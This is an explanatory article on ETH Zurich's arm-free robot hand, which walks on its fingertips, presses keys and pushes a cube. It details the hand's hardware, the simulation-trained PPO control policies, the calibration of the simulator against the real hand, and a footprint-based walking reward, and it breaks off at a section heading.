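# The ETH Zurich robot hand that walks, types and plays a video game

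## What the hand did and how it is built

In September 2026 three researchers at ETH Zurich, a technical university in Switzerland, showed a robot hand that works without an arm. The hand stands and walks on its fingertips. It can also stand still on some of its fingers while another presses the arrow keys of a computer keyboard. It used this ability to complete two levels of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. In a separate test it walked to a plastic cube and pushed it to a target.

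The researchers, Amirhossein Kazemipour, Hehui Zheng and Robert Katzschmann, work in the university's Soft Robotics Lab. The hand is a commercial product for humanoid robots, not their own design. It is shaped like a human hand, with an opposed thumb and fingers of unequal length. A hand like this normally sits at the end of an arm, which carries it to an object and holds it steady, so the fingers only have to grasp.

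*This Robotic Hand Walks on Its Fingers* (Öz, 2026) reports the main results. The hand crawled over 14 surfaces, including wooden floors, metal grating, grass and gravel, while a person steered it with a gamepad. It averaged 9.3 centimetres per second on a mat. It got back onto its fingertips in 21 of 25 trials that started with it fallen over, and it pressed the correct arrow key on 29 of 32 commands. A human operator chose the moves in Sokoban. In the cube task, a camera above the table tracked the cube and the hand.

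The hand did all of its walking untethered, running on its own battery and computer with no cable attached. When it walked under gamepad control, a person still decided where it went.

### When the work appeared

Kazemipour, Zheng and Katzschmann posted a video and a preprint, a paper that authors put online before a journal publishes it, in mid-September 2026. On 18 September, Фокин (2026) described the hand, its training and its tests in *Рука андроида стала самостоятельной* ("An android's hand has become independent") for the Russian science site N + 1. Beckendorf (2026) wrote about the hand the next day in *Teaching A Robot Hand To Walk* on Hackaday, a site for people who build electronics.

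General technology sites followed at the end of September. Landymore (2026) published *Lord Have Mercy as Researchers Create Walking Disembodied Hand* in Futurism on 27 September. On 28 September, Leong (2026) included the typing and the game in a headline, *Creepy Robot Hand Crawls Across Desks, Types And Plays Retro PC Games*. In Popular Science on 2 October, DeGeurin (2026) also suggested, in *Severed robot hand looks like a futuristic Thing from ‘The Addams Family’*, that the machine "could help future humanoid robots". ScienceAlert published Öz's article, which includes interviews with Kazemipour and Katzschmann, on 8 November.

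The hand was first shown in September. People often date it to October, probably because of the Popular Science article and the Halloween jokes that went with it.

### The hand and the module on its back

The robot is a right hand made by the Chinese company WUJI. The researchers report that it weighs 738 grams and has 20 powered joints, four in each finger. They attached an 80-gram module to its back, bringing the total weight to 818 grams. The module holds a battery, a Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W (a very small, cheap computer on a single circuit board) and an inertial measurement unit, a chip that senses tilt and rotation like the one a phone uses to rotate its screen. The researchers left the fingers unchanged and kept the maker's software for moving the joints.

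That restraint is much of what is new here. DeGeurin points out that engineers had built walking robot hands before, but with fingers of equal length so that the hand could balance. This helps the hand walk but makes it less capable as a hand, because people's skill with tools depends partly on their uneven fingers and opposed thumb.

Published weights for the hand differ. MyBotShop's reseller page, *Wuji Robotic Hand v1.0*, gives a length of about 201 millimetres, close to that of an adult's hand, and a weight under 600 grams. In *Wuji Hand & Wuji Glove*, written for the maker's North American distributor, Huang (2026) reports about 580 grams. Humanoid.Guide's product listing, *WUJI Hand*, gives 0.9 kilograms on one line and "skeleton < 600 g" on another. The lower figures seem to cover only the bare mechanism. The researchers' 738 grams is the relevant figure for a hand that has to carry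 itself.

The price is more settled, at $16,000 per hand before tax and tariffs according to Huang. Humanoid.Guide and a comparison table in *MIDAS Hand* (2026), a paper on a rival design, give the same figure. The table also lists the open-source LEAP hand at about $2,000 and the Sharpa Wave at about $50,000. Beckendorf thought a walking hand was already within reach of hobbyists, but few of them will start from this one at $16,000. They would be more likely to choose the LEAP hand, but it is about 30% larger than a human hand, weighs around a kilogram and has 16 joints instead of 20, so reproducing the result on it would take new work.

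Strength does not seem to be the main obstacle. The 818-gram machine weighs about 8 newtons, or 1.6 newtons per finger if all five share the load equally. Both resellers say one fingertip can exert about 15 newtons, nearly twice the weight of the whole machine. A finger cannot exert that much force in every posture and may not sustain it for long. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, lists heat and limited force per finger among the main weaknesses of hands with motors in their joints. Even so, the fingers are easily strong enough for standing and slow walking.

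### Joints, motors and degrees of freedom

A joint is a place where two rigid parts can move against each other, as at a knuckle. A degree of freedom is one independent way a mechanism can move. A door hinge has one, while a human shoulder has three, since the upper arm can swing forward, swing sideways and twist.

Makers of robot hands often advertise degrees of freedom, but the number can mislead because a hand may have more joints than motors to move them. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), another survey, the Shadow Hand has 24 joints but can drive only 20 independently, and the Pisa/IIT SoftHand drives 19 joints from a single motor. Such a hand can close around an object very well, but it could not walk like the one in Zurich because it can't lift one finger while the others stay down. Each of the WUJI hand's 20 joints has its own motor, so the hand has 20 degrees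 of freedom and each finger can step independently.

The location of the motors also matters. In many capable hands, motors in the forearm pull on cables, called tendons, that bend the fingers. This keeps the fingers light, but the hand can't work without the forearm. Cables also rub, stretch and go slack, so the relation between motor and finger movement drifts and needs recalibration. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* counts this as a drawback. The WUJI hand has small motors inside the finger joints, so it carries its whole drive system with it, and a given turn of the motor moves the joint by a predictable amount. This makes the joint easier to simulate on a computer, and the researchers' training method depends on simulation.

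Humanoid.Guide describes the WUJI joints as self-locking, and the researchers also treat them as joints that an outside force cannot push back. Sellers call the design "direct drive", though that label often suggests a backdrivable joint, meaning one that gives way when pushed. Because the joints lock, the fingers do not sag under the body's weight when the hand walks. They also do not give when a fingertip lands hard or catches on an edge, so the shock that a human finger would soften passes into the rest of the hand.

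### From a command to a movement

Two layers of software control the hand. The lower layer is the position controller, which the maker built in. It receives a requested angle for a joint, compares it with the joint's current angle, and drives the motor until the two match. The hand measures these angles with 40 encoders (small rotation sensors), two for each joint. According to MyBotShop, the control can run up to 1,000 times per second. The position controller does not plan the walking, so if it receives a poor set of angles, it will still carry them out and the hand will fall over.

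The upper layer is a policy, a trained neural network that supplies the joint angles. According to Beckendorf, the network takes in the hand's previous movements, its present state and its current goal, and outputs the next set of joint positions. The position controller moves the joints to those positions, the sensors register the result, and the cycle repeats. The network also receives the operator's command, which for walking might be "forward" or "turn right", without specifying which finger should move.

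The sensor readings amount to proprioception, the sense of one's own body that lets people touch their nose with their eyes closed. The readings cover the angles of the joints and the tilt and rotation of the whole hand. They do not include sight, and the hand has no touch sensors either, according to the comparison table in *MIDAS Hand*. The hand can therefore detect that it is leaning, but not what it is standing on or where a keyboard lies.

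The researchers used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, instead of programming the finger movements by hand. The policy tries movements, a formula scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that high-scoring movements become more frequent. The score, called the reward, is a sum of bonuses and penalties, each weighted by how much it should count. Öz gives the examples of a bonus for progress in the requested direction and a penalty for excessive rocking. The choice of terms and weights matters a great deal because the procedure improves only the score. If the reward counted only speed, a policy that dragged the hand along on its knuckles could score as well as one that walked.

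Early in training almost every attempt ends in a fall, and that many falls would break a $16,000 hand. The researchers therefore train the policy on a simulated hand first, then load it onto the real one. This step, called simulation-to-real transfer, often fails because a policy can come to depend on details the simulator gets wrong, such as how quickly a joint responds or how easily a fingertip slides. Kazemipour and his colleagues measured both on the real hand and adjusted the simulator to match.

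### Why standing on fingers is hard

A robot that stands or moves slowly stays up if its centre of mass lies above its support polygon. The centre of mass is the point at which the robot's weight balances. The support polygon is the area a rubber band would enclose if stretched around all the points where the robot touches the ground. This area is large for a table with a leg at each corner and very small for a person on tiptoe.

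The rule follows from a short calculation. Suppose that the hand stands still on flat ground, that its fingertips touch at the points p₁ to pₙ, and that the ground pushes up on them with forces f₁ to fₙ. Two conditions must hold. The forces together must equal the weight W:

f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ = W

Their turning effects must also cancel, or the hand would start to rotate. If c is the point on the ground directly below the centre of mass, this gives

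f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₙpₙ = Wc

Dividing by W shows that c is an average of the contact points, weighted by the share of the load each fingertip bears. The ground can only push fingertips up, so no share can be negative, and the average always falls inside the polygon. If c moves outside it, upward pushes cannot balance the hand, and it tips over the nearest edge. Fast runners can break this rule because they are already falling towards their next step, but a hand moving at 9 centimetres per second has little momentum to help it.

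In the ETH hand's resting pose, called its stance, all five fingertips are on the ground and the polygon they form is as large as it can get. Each step removes a corner, and how much this affects balance depends on which finger lifts. Öz suggests resting the fingertips of one hand on a table and lifting one finger. The others keep the hand steady, but the arm helps. Without an arm, lifting the middle finger would change little, since its neighbours stand on either side of it. Lifting the thumb leaves four fingertips in a shallow row with a narrow strip of ground between them, and the body has to lean over that strip before the thumb comes up. "The fingers have different lengths and a thumb off to one side," Kazemipour told Öz, and this makes walking awkward.

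The motors make balancing harder because they sit in the fingers. A finger that swings forward carries a fair amount of weight with it, so the centre of mass shifts at the same moment as the support polygon shrinks. A walking dog's legs also shift its centre of mass, but its heavy trunk keeps the effect small, whereas the hand has only a palm and 80 grams of electronics.

Most robots that both travel and handle objects use wheels or legs to carry the body and an arm to handle the objects. The ETH hand must use the same five fingers to move its body, hold it up and handle objects, and these jobs compete. A finger that reaches for a key no longer bears weight. When it presses the key, the key pushes back on the outstretched fingertip, where the force has leverage over the whole hand. The remaining fingers have to absorb that force without shifting, because if the body moves by a centimetre,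 the fingertip moves too and can land on the wrong key. Handling an object with some fingers while the others carry the weight is called self-supported manipulation. The researchers trained separate policies for walking, getting up after a fall, pressing keys and pushing the cube.

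## How a policy trained in simulation controls the real hand

The walking policy runs 50 times a second on the small computer on the hand's back. Each time, it receives a list of numbers from the sensors and the operator and returns 20 numbers, each a small change to one joint's target angle. The researchers trained this policy on a simulated hand, so how well it works on the real one depends largely on how closely the two hands match.

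### One control step

At each step, the policy receives 46 input numbers that all the skills share. Twenty are the current joint angles. Three give the direction of gravity relative to the hand, which shows how far and which way it is leaning, and three give its rotation rate about each axis. The last 20 are the policy's outputs from the previous step. These 46 numbers don't include the hand's compass heading or its speed over the ground.

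Each skill then adds its own task inputs. Walking adds three, which carry the movement command.

A single set of readings is like a photograph. It shows where a finger is but not whether the finger is moving. The policy therefore receives the latest eight samples of every number, which for walking makes

(46 + 3) × 8 = 392 inputs.

The oldest sample is 140 milliseconds older than the newest. The differences between successive angles show how fast each joint is turning, and comparing past outputs with past angles shows how far the joints lag behind their commands. A finger that stops short of its target may have hit something, which is a useful clue because the hand has no touch sensors. Feng, Leung and colleagues (2026) made a similar choice in *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation*, where they trained a WUJI hand to use scissors and a screwdriver.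 They gave their policy joint angles from two successive moments and left out measured joint speeds, which are noisy on real hardware.

The 392 numbers pass through a neural network with three layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple curve. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, as is usual in such networks, the number of weights is

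392 × 512 + 512 × 256 + 256 × 128 + 128 × 20 = 367,104.

Running the policy fifty times a second takes about 18 million multiplications per second, a small load even for a Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W. Training requires much more computation and runs on a different machine.

The network's 20 outputs can be any size, so the software limits them before they reach the joints. For each joint the change in the target angle is

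Δq = s × tanh(a),

where a is the network's output for that joint and s is a fixed scale. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. An output of 0.5 becomes 0.46, while an output of 5 or 500 becomes almost exactly 1. The software adds Δq to the old target, and the position controller drives the joint towards the new one. Since the position controller can run up to 1,000 times a second, it can correct the joint about 20 times before the policy issues its next change.

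### How fast the targets can move

The scale sets a speed limit. With s = 0.060 radians and 50 steps a second, a target can move by at most 0.060 × 50 = 3.0 radians per second. (A radian is about 57 degrees.) The researchers chose a different scale for each of these three skills:

| Skill | Scale, in radians | Largest change per step | Fastest target motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.060 | 3.4° | 3.0 radians per second |
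| Pressing keys | 0.028 | 1.6° | 1.4 radians per second |
| Pushing the cube | 0.040 | 2.3° | 2.0 radians per second |

The researchers measured joint speeds of up to about 2.8 radians per second. The walking limit is just above that, so the policy can use nearly all of the motors' speed. The limit for pressing keys is half the measured speed, which makes sense because a sudden movement could shift the fingers that hold the hand up.

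With a much larger scale, such as s = 0.6, one step could put the target 0.6 radians ahead of the joint, which would need about 0.2 seconds to catch up. The policy would produce ten more outputs in that time, and most of them would have no effect because the joint would already be moving at full speed.

In many walking robots, the policy instead outputs an offset from a fixed resting posture. *Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) describes four-legged robots at another ETH Zurich laboratory that work this way. An offset lets a leg's target jump a long way in a single control step. Adding small changes to the target prevents such jumps, but it also makes the hand slower to respond when it needs to catch itself.

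### How the policy improves

The researchers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method from 2017, to turn scores into changes in the network's weights. Bjelonic and his co-authors describe PPO as a common basis for controlling legged robots.

PPO trains two networks together. The actor is the policy. The critic only predicts how much reward a hand will collect from its present situation onwards.

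A round of training begins with 4,096 simulated hands running the current policy for 24 steps, or just under half a second. The program adds a little randomness to the policy's outputs, so hands in similar positions make slightly different movements. It records what each hand sensed and did, and the reward it received.

The program then calculates how much better or worse each movement turned out than the critic had predicted. This difference is called the advantage. If the critic predicts 10 points and the hand earns 12, the advantage is +2. If the hand earns 7, it is −3. The half-second recording is too short to show every consequence of a movement, so the program uses the critic's prediction at the end of the recording to estimate the rewards that would have followed.

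Next the program adjusts the actor's weights to make movements with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It does this cautiously. Let r be the probability of a movement under the adjusted policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be the advantage. PPO tries to increase the average of

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where "clip" holds r between the two limits and ε is a small number, usually 0.2. If a movement has a positive advantage, this quantity stops growing once the movement has become 20% more likely, so the program gains nothing by going further in that round. The caution is necessary because the recordings come from the old policy. A policy that changed a great deal at once would bring the hand into positions that the recordings do not cover, and the calculated advantages would no longer apply.

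The program also uses the rewards the hands collected to correct the critic's predictions. It then throws the recordings away, and the 4,096 hands start a new round with the slightly better policy.

### Why the critic may know more

The critic receives data from the simulator that the actor does not. The real hand does not need this data, because the critic runs only during training.

The critic's extra information makes the scoring fairer. Suppose two simulated hands have the same sensor readings, but one is on a slippery floor and the other on a rough one. Both make the same movement, and the first slips. A critic that isn't given the floor's friction will predict the same reward for both, so the slip will count against a sound movement. If the critic is given the friction, it will predict a lower reward on the slippery floor, and the advantage will come closer to measuring the movement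 itself.

Bjelonic and colleagues gave the actor 48 inputs and the critic 353. The critic's extra inputs included the ground's friction, which feet were touching the ground and a map of the ground's height around the robot. Feng and colleagues gave their critic the exact fingertip positions and joint speeds. The actor doesn't get such data because the real machine cannot supply them reliably. If the policy learned to walk using an exact friction reading, that input would be missing on a real gravel path.

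### Half a year of practice

The training volume follows from the size of a round. With 8,000 rounds, which engineers call iterations, the walking policy goes through

4,096 × 24 × 8,000 = 786,432,000 steps.

At 20 milliseconds a step, that is about 182 days of simulated time, of which each simulated hand contributes only 64 minutes. A single real hand would have to practise day and night for six months to match it. Some robots learn on the real machine, including one that plays video games, but this method is poorly suited to a crawling hand because it falls over when it starts learning.

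The hand then needs another 5,000 iterations to adapt to the module on its back. The module adds about 11% to the hand's weight and raises its centre of mass, so a gait learned without it may no longer keep the hand balanced. If each iteration covers as much simulated practice as the earlier ones, this adds another 114 days.

Such numbers have become ordinary because simulators now run on graphics processors, the chips that also train neural networks. According to *Isaac Lab* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on its robot simulator, older simulators calculated the physics on a computer's main processor and sent the results to the graphics processor for learning, which slowed the whole process. When one chip does both, it can simulate thousands of copies of a robot at once. The paper credits this design, which NVIDIA introduced in an earlier simulator called Isaac Gym, with cutting training times from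 days to hours. PPO benefits more than most methods because it discards its data after every round and needs a large new batch each time.

Speed does nothing for accuracy, though. A policy can practise for 182 days on the wrong hand.

### Matching the simulator to the hand

A manufacturer's computer model usually gives the shape and size of each part correctly, but it is less reliable about how the joints move. *PyRUA-Dex* (2026), a paper on two-handed robot manipulation, reports that the joints in the manufacturer's model differed from those of the real hand by 0.8 to 3.1 degrees on the same test motions. One joint of the little finger could bend to 25 degrees on the real hand but only to 15 in the model. Fitting the model to measurements reduced the error to between 0.12 and 0.18 degrees, about as small as the real hand's error in following commands.

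Engineers call this process system identification. They send the real joint a known series of commands, record how it moves, send the simulated joint the same commands, and adjust the simulator's settings until the two motions match. *AdaDexTrack* (2026), another paper on robot hands, uses smooth back-and-forth commands of many speeds and sizes and fits separate stiffness and damping values for each joint.

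Kazemipour told Öz that "carefully matching the simulation to the real hardware" was one of the keys to making the hand walk. Four settings matter most to that match.

**Joint stiffness.** Simulators usually treat a position-controlled joint as a spring that pulls towards the target angle, with some damping to stop it bouncing:

torque = k × (target angle − actual angle) − d × joint speed.

The stiffness k determines how far the joint sags under a load. In the recordings, a stiffer joint follows its target more closely. The researchers found that the real joints were 15 to 22 times as stiff as those in the nominal model. A load that bends a real joint by half a degree would therefore bend the same joint in the uncorrected simulator by 7.5 to 11 degrees. A policy trained on fingers this soft would learn to command angles well beyond the ones it needed, because the body's weight would push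 the fingers back. On the real hand, the fingers would reach those angles and push the body upwards.

The factor describes the simulator's settings more than the physical hand. Bjelonic and colleagues point out that multiplying a joint's inertia, damping and control stiffness by the same number leaves its free motion unchanged. Engineers therefore cannot use recordings of free motion to determine each value separately, so the stiffness they fit depends partly on the inertia they assume. Training needs a simulated joint that moves like the real one, and many combinations of settings can produce that motion.

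*Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) reports that the LEAP hand has the same problem as the WUJI hand. The simulator's standard joint drive could not reproduce the LEAP hand's real motion, and the hand's motors had almost no damping.

**Delay.** In the recordings, a joint starts to follow a command about 19 milliseconds after the command changes, a delay of almost one full control step. At 2.8 radians per second, a joint turns three degrees in that time. A policy trained without the delay would correct each wobble too late, when the hand might already be swinging back, and the correction could make the wobble worse. *Isaac Lab* includes a joint model that simulates the delay by holding back every command for a chosen number of simulation steps. The fitted delay was only 7.5 milliseconds on two of the four-legged robots from the other ETH laboratory.

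**The command filter.** A filter with a cut-off of 3 hertz (cycles per second) smooths the commands on their way to the joints. Slow changes pass through almost untouched, while rapid ones shrink. In the simplest filter of this type, the share of a back-and-forth command that gets through at frequency f is

1 / √(1 + (f/3)²).

The filter preserves 95% of the command's amplitude at one cycle per second, 71% at three and 29% at ten. At 25 cycles per second, the fastest alternation that a policy running 50 times a second can produce, only 12% remains. The filter protects the gears from jitter, but it also makes the joint follow a steadily moving target about 53 milliseconds late. In a recording, its effect is visible as rounded corners where the command changed sharply.

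*Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a review of work on two-legged robots, reports that when a simulator leaves out such filtering, the policy becomes too aggressive or gets its timing wrong, and the real robot becomes unstable. On the hand, the filter and the delay together would make a joint lag its command by about 72 milliseconds, or between three and four control steps. This lag helps explain why the policy's input includes eight samples, since several recent commands are still on their way to the fingers when the policy chooses the next one.

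The researchers measured a friction coefficient of 0.88 for the sliding fingertips, so a fingertip slips when the sideways force on it exceeds 88% of the force pressing it down. A fingertip carrying a fifth of the machine's weight, about 1.6 newtons, can push sideways with roughly 1.4 newtons before it slips. If the simulated fingertips gripped better than the real ones, the policy would learn to push off too hard, and the real hand would slide without getting far. If they gripped worse, the policy could learn to shuffle, and the dragging fingertips would catch on the real floor.

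### What calibration is worth

The clearest test of calibration was on a larger robot, ANYmal, a four-legged machine of about 53 kilograms. Bjelonic and colleagues hung it in the air and recorded its joints moving in ever faster swings for about 20 seconds. They then ran the same commands on 4,096 simulated copies, each with different values for the inertia, damping, friction and angle offset of each joint, and for a single delay across the whole robot. A search program kept the values whose simulated motion came closest to the recorded motion and varied them again, repeating this for 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card. With four values per joint plus the delay, a robot with 12 joints has 49 values to fit, and a hand with 20 joints would have 81.

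The researchers trained one policy on the fitted model and another on the plain description of the robot, with the same rewards and simulated surroundings. When told to walk forward at one metre per second, the robot using the policy trained on the plain description lost control within about three seconds, and a crane had to catch it. With the policy trained on the fitted model, the robot walked steadily at about 0.85 metres per second.

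It is uncertain how far this carries over to a hand. Bjelonic and colleagues found that modelling errors matter more as a robot steps faster, so they should matter less for this hand, which moves at only 9.3 centimetres per second. But Feng and colleagues found that small errors in friction, flexibility or shape affect skilled handling of objects more than walking, because the errors build up for as long as the fingers stay in contact. They tested hands that held tools while something else supported the wrist. The ETH hand has to control its contact with the ground and the object at the same time, so pressing keys and pushing a cube probably depend more on the calibration than crawling does.

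### Varying the simulated hands

Even a careful measurement applies only to the conditions under which it was made. Friction on grass differs from friction on the test surface, and joints change as they warm up and wear. The researchers therefore used domain randomization, varying the friction, mass and controller gains across the simulated hands. The gains determine how hard the controller drives a joint towards its target. A movement that works only at a friction of exactly 0.88 earns little reward on slipperier ground, so training favours movements that work across the range.

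The idea first became popular for vision. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a survey, traces it to a 2017 system that learned to locate objects from artificial images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and could then locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. OpenAI later used random variation to train a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube. In a 2018 experiment, however, variation alone had not been enough to get a four-legged robot walking. Its makers first had to improve their model of the motors, then vary only what remained uncertain.

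Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared measurement and variation directly. They used a simulated pendulum with a hidden mass and length in place of a real robot, and trained controllers to swing it up and balance it. A controller trained on the wrong values scored −771, where higher is better. Using ten recordings of the hidden pendulum raised the score to −344. Training across the whole plausible range of masses and lengths, without any recordings, gave −749, hardly better than training on the wrong values. That controller had to suit every possible pendulum, so it was mediocre on the hidden one.

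That result favours measuring first, but the pendulum was an easy case. It had two unknown values, and the simulator used exactly the right equations. A hand walking over gravel has delays, play in its gears and contact with the ground. Rizvi and Tomar expect variation to be more useful where the equations describe such things incompletely.

Laboratories today use the two methods in different proportions. Bjelonic and colleagues kept the joint properties fixed after fitting them, but still varied the ground friction and gave the simulated robots random pushes. *PyRUA-Dex* varied whatever its measurements had left uncertain. Kazemipour and colleagues also combined measurement with variation, and the quantities they varied included the controller gains. This makes the policy's task harder, because it cannot sense the gains or the friction and has to choose movements that work despite the differences.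 The eight samples help here too, since a joint's weak response shows in its recent angles.

### A separate policy for each skill

The separate policies for walking, getting up, pressing keys and pushing the cube share the same 46 inputs and method of changing joint targets. They differ in their task inputs and in the rewards used to train them. For example, the pushing policy also needs the positions of the cube and its target, which the hand's own sensors cannot detect.

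Separate training makes each problem easier. Walking needs a reward for travelling, while pressing keys needs one that keeps the supporting fingers in place. A single network trained on both would have to learn when each applies, and improving one skill could worsen the other. With separate policies, the researchers could also apply the slower speed limit for key presses without slowing the walk.

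The drawback is that a person or a program has to choose which policy to run. After a fall, software does part of this automatically. The recovery policy raises the hand, and once a detector registers that it is upright, the software moves the fingers smoothly into the starting stance for walking. This handover works because the first skill ends close to where the next one starts. Walking up to a keyboard and then typing would be harder, since the hand would have to stop with its fingers lined up with the keys, and neither the walking policy nor the typing policy uses a camera to find them. Öz says the team's next challenge is to combine the skills into longer tasks.

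## Walking on fingers of unequal length

Most rewards for walking robots come from work on machines with two or four matching legs. Kazemipour, Zheng and Katzschmann wrote a new one that compares, in its main part, each fingertip's position with that fingertip's own place in the hand's stance, so it works even though no two fingers are alike. They trained the hand in their calibrated simulator using proximal policy optimization, the same learning method that many two- and four-legged robots use.

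### A body with no mirror image

D'Elia, Zhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *SKooP* that most legged robots have a left half that mirrors the right, which reduces the practice they need. If a robot has learned to turn left, software can swap the roles of its left and right legs so that the same skill turns it right.

Mittal, Rudin and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies*, describe three ways to build this into training. Engineers can add a mirrored copy of every recorded movement to the training data. They can design a network that always gives mirrored answers to mirrored situations. Or they can penalise the policy when its answers fail to match:

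penalty = |M(π(s)) − π(M(s))|²

Here, s is the robot's situation, π(s) is the policy's output and M swaps left and right. The penalty is zero if mirroring the situation simply mirrors the movement. In the paper's own tests on four simulated tasks, adding mirrored copies worked best.

Built-in symmetry can help a lot. In *Beyond Topology*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot only on commands to turn one way. Its network had mirror symmetry built in, and the real robot could turn on the spot in the other direction for 15 seconds without further training. D'Elia and her co-authors trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk on its hind legs and push open a door that opened to the right. With ordinary training, it succeeded about 70% of the time, but it never managed a door that opened to the left. An existing method with built-in symmetry succeeded about 40% of the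 time on either door, so it did worse than ordinary training on the right-opening door.

Mirroring works only if it leaves both the reward and the physics unchanged, as Mittal and colleagues point out. A four-legged robot comes close enough to meeting this condition. But the mirror image of a right hand is a left hand, so mirrored recordings would have given the researchers practice data for a hand they did not have. Pairing off the fingers would not help either. With the middle finger on the centre line, the index finger could perhaps stand in for the ring finger, but the little finger would be paired with the thumb. Some designers avoid the problem by building a symmetrical hand, like the one in EPFL's *Reversible, detachable robotic hand redefines dexterity*.

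### Who steps when

Engineers also often prescribe the timing of a robot's steps. *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition* (Siekmann, Godse and colleagues, 2020) does this for a two-legged robot called Cassie. It splits each leg's cycle into a swing phase, when the foot should be in the air, and a stance phase, when it should be on the ground. The reward penalises any force on the foot during swing and any movement of the foot during stance. The robot walks if one leg runs half a cycle behind the other, and hops if both run together.

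Four legs need more offsets, and *Walk These Ways* (Margolis and Agrawal, 2022) uses three. An operator can change them while the robot is moving to produce a trot, a pace or a bound. *Towards Dynamic Quadrupedal Gaits* (2025) takes a similar approach, writing symmetries of timing and body into the reward. The resulting single policy can trot, bound, half-bound and gallop.

These schedules are easy to write because animals and earlier robots have shown which ones work, and because matching legs can take equal turns. Neither is true of a hand. Even if only one finger lifts at a time, five fingers can take turns in 24 orders, and each may need a different amount of time in the air. Lifting the thumb upsets the balance much more than lifting the middle finger, so giving each finger an equal share of the cycle would probably work poorly.

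*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports success in training four-legged robots with fairly simple rewards that do not encourage any particular gait. But Siekmann and his co-authors found that rewarding only forward movement leads to very different behaviour from one training run to the next, and Margolis and Agrawal argue that gaits learned from the task alone have not transferred to real robots. The ETH researchers needed a reward that gave the fingers some guidance without assuming that they were alike.

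### A level frame for a tilted palm

A walking reward needs reference directions to distinguish forward progress from sideways drift, and leaning from standing upright. On a four-legged robot, engineers can take these directions from the trunk, which is level when the robot stands, but the hand's palm is tilted when the hand stands.

Suppose that the resting tilt is 20 degrees. A common penalty for leaning takes the direction of gravity as an arrow of length one, and adds up the squares of its two horizontal parts as seen from the robot's body:

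tilt penalty = gₓ² + gᵧ²

For a body that leans by an angle θ, this penalty is sin²θ before the reward's weight is applied. A hand holding its 20° stance perfectly would therefore get a penalty of sin²(20°), or 0.117. The policy could reduce the penalty by levelling the palm, but that would move the fingers out of the posture in which they stand best.

The researchers corrected for the resting tilt by defining a control frame, a set of directions that is level when the hand is in its stance. A fixed rotation converts the palm's directions into those of the control frame. With this change, the same penalty is zero in the stance, whichever way the hand faces, and grows only when the hand leans away from that posture. A lean of 10 degrees gives a penalty of 0.030. "Forward", "sideways" and "up" also keep their ordinary meanings in the control frame, which matters for the next part of the reward.

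### The footprint objective

The footprint objective is a penalty on the distance between each fingertip and its place in the stance:

footprint reward = −30 × Σ [0.25 × (Δx)² + (Δy)² + (Δz)²]

The sum covers all five fingertips. For each one, Δx, Δy and Δz are the fore-aft, sideways and vertical distances in metres from its place. The factor of 0.25 reduces the penalty for fore-aft movement, since fingers have to move that way to walk.

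For a fingertip 1 centimetre from its place, the squared distance is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If the displacement is fore-aft, the cost is

30 × 0.25 × 0.0001 = 0.00075.

If it is sideways or vertical, the cost is

30 × 1 × 0.0001 = 0.003.

Because the distances are squared, small movements are almost free and large ones quickly become expensive:

| Displacement of one fingertip | Fore-aft cost | Sideways or vertical cost |
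|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.00075 | 0.003 |
| 2 cm | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| 3 cm | 0.00675 | 0.027 |

Squaring the distance also favours strides centred on the fingertip's place in the stance. Suppose a fingertip sweeps steadily from 1.5 centimetres behind its place to 1.5 centimetres ahead of it. Its squared distance averages 0.75 square centimetres, for an average penalty of 0.00056. If the same sweep is centred 1 centimetre too far forward, the average squared distance rises to 1.75 square centimetres and the penalty more than doubles, to 0.0013. A finger that consistently reaches too far ahead or trails behind therefore lowers the score even if its strides are the right length.

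Each finger moves around its own place, so the fingers do not need to match. The reward does not specify which finger should move first, and Öz describes it as guiding the hand towards a workable gait without prescribing every step. Keeping the fingertips near their places should also help with balance, because the support polygon is largest in the stance.

Margolis and Agrawal's reward similarly penalises the distance between a foot and a target position, but their target moves according to the robot's speed and step schedule. They chose a moving target because rewarding a constant distance between the left and right feet would penalise fast turns, in which the feet have to move sideways relative to each other.

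The ETH hand's fixed targets could have the same drawback, but it would probably be small at the hand's speed. If the hand turns at 10 degrees per second, a fingertip 8 centimetres ahead of the hand's centre moves sideways by about 2 millimetres in a seventh of a second, which adds a penalty of only 0.00012.

A penalty like this can also be too strong. The robot can avoid it entirely by standing still, and Margolis and Agrawal warn that a robot may abandon its task if the penalties outweigh the reward for doing it. The footprint objective can therefore work only if the reward for moving as commanded is large enough.

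### Lifting and swinging the fingers

The footprint objective penalizes raising a fingertip by 1 centimetre four times as much as moving it forward by the same distance. By itself, it would favour dragging the fingertips along the ground, so the researchers added a lift objective, which rewards stepping in a rhythm. Each finger's step rate rises from 1 to 3.5 steps a second.

A finger has 50 control steps to lift, swing forward, land and push when the hand steps at 1 hertz, but only 14 at 3.5 hertz. At the faster rate, the command filter lets through only 65% of a back-and-forth movement, so a policy that stepped much faster still would lose most of its movement. If the hand stepped at 3.5 hertz while walking at 9.3 centimetres per second, it would advance about 2.7 centimetres per cycle.

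The direction objective rewards fingers in the air for swinging in the direction the hand should travel, so that they land where they can next push the hand along.

### Seven rewards in simulation

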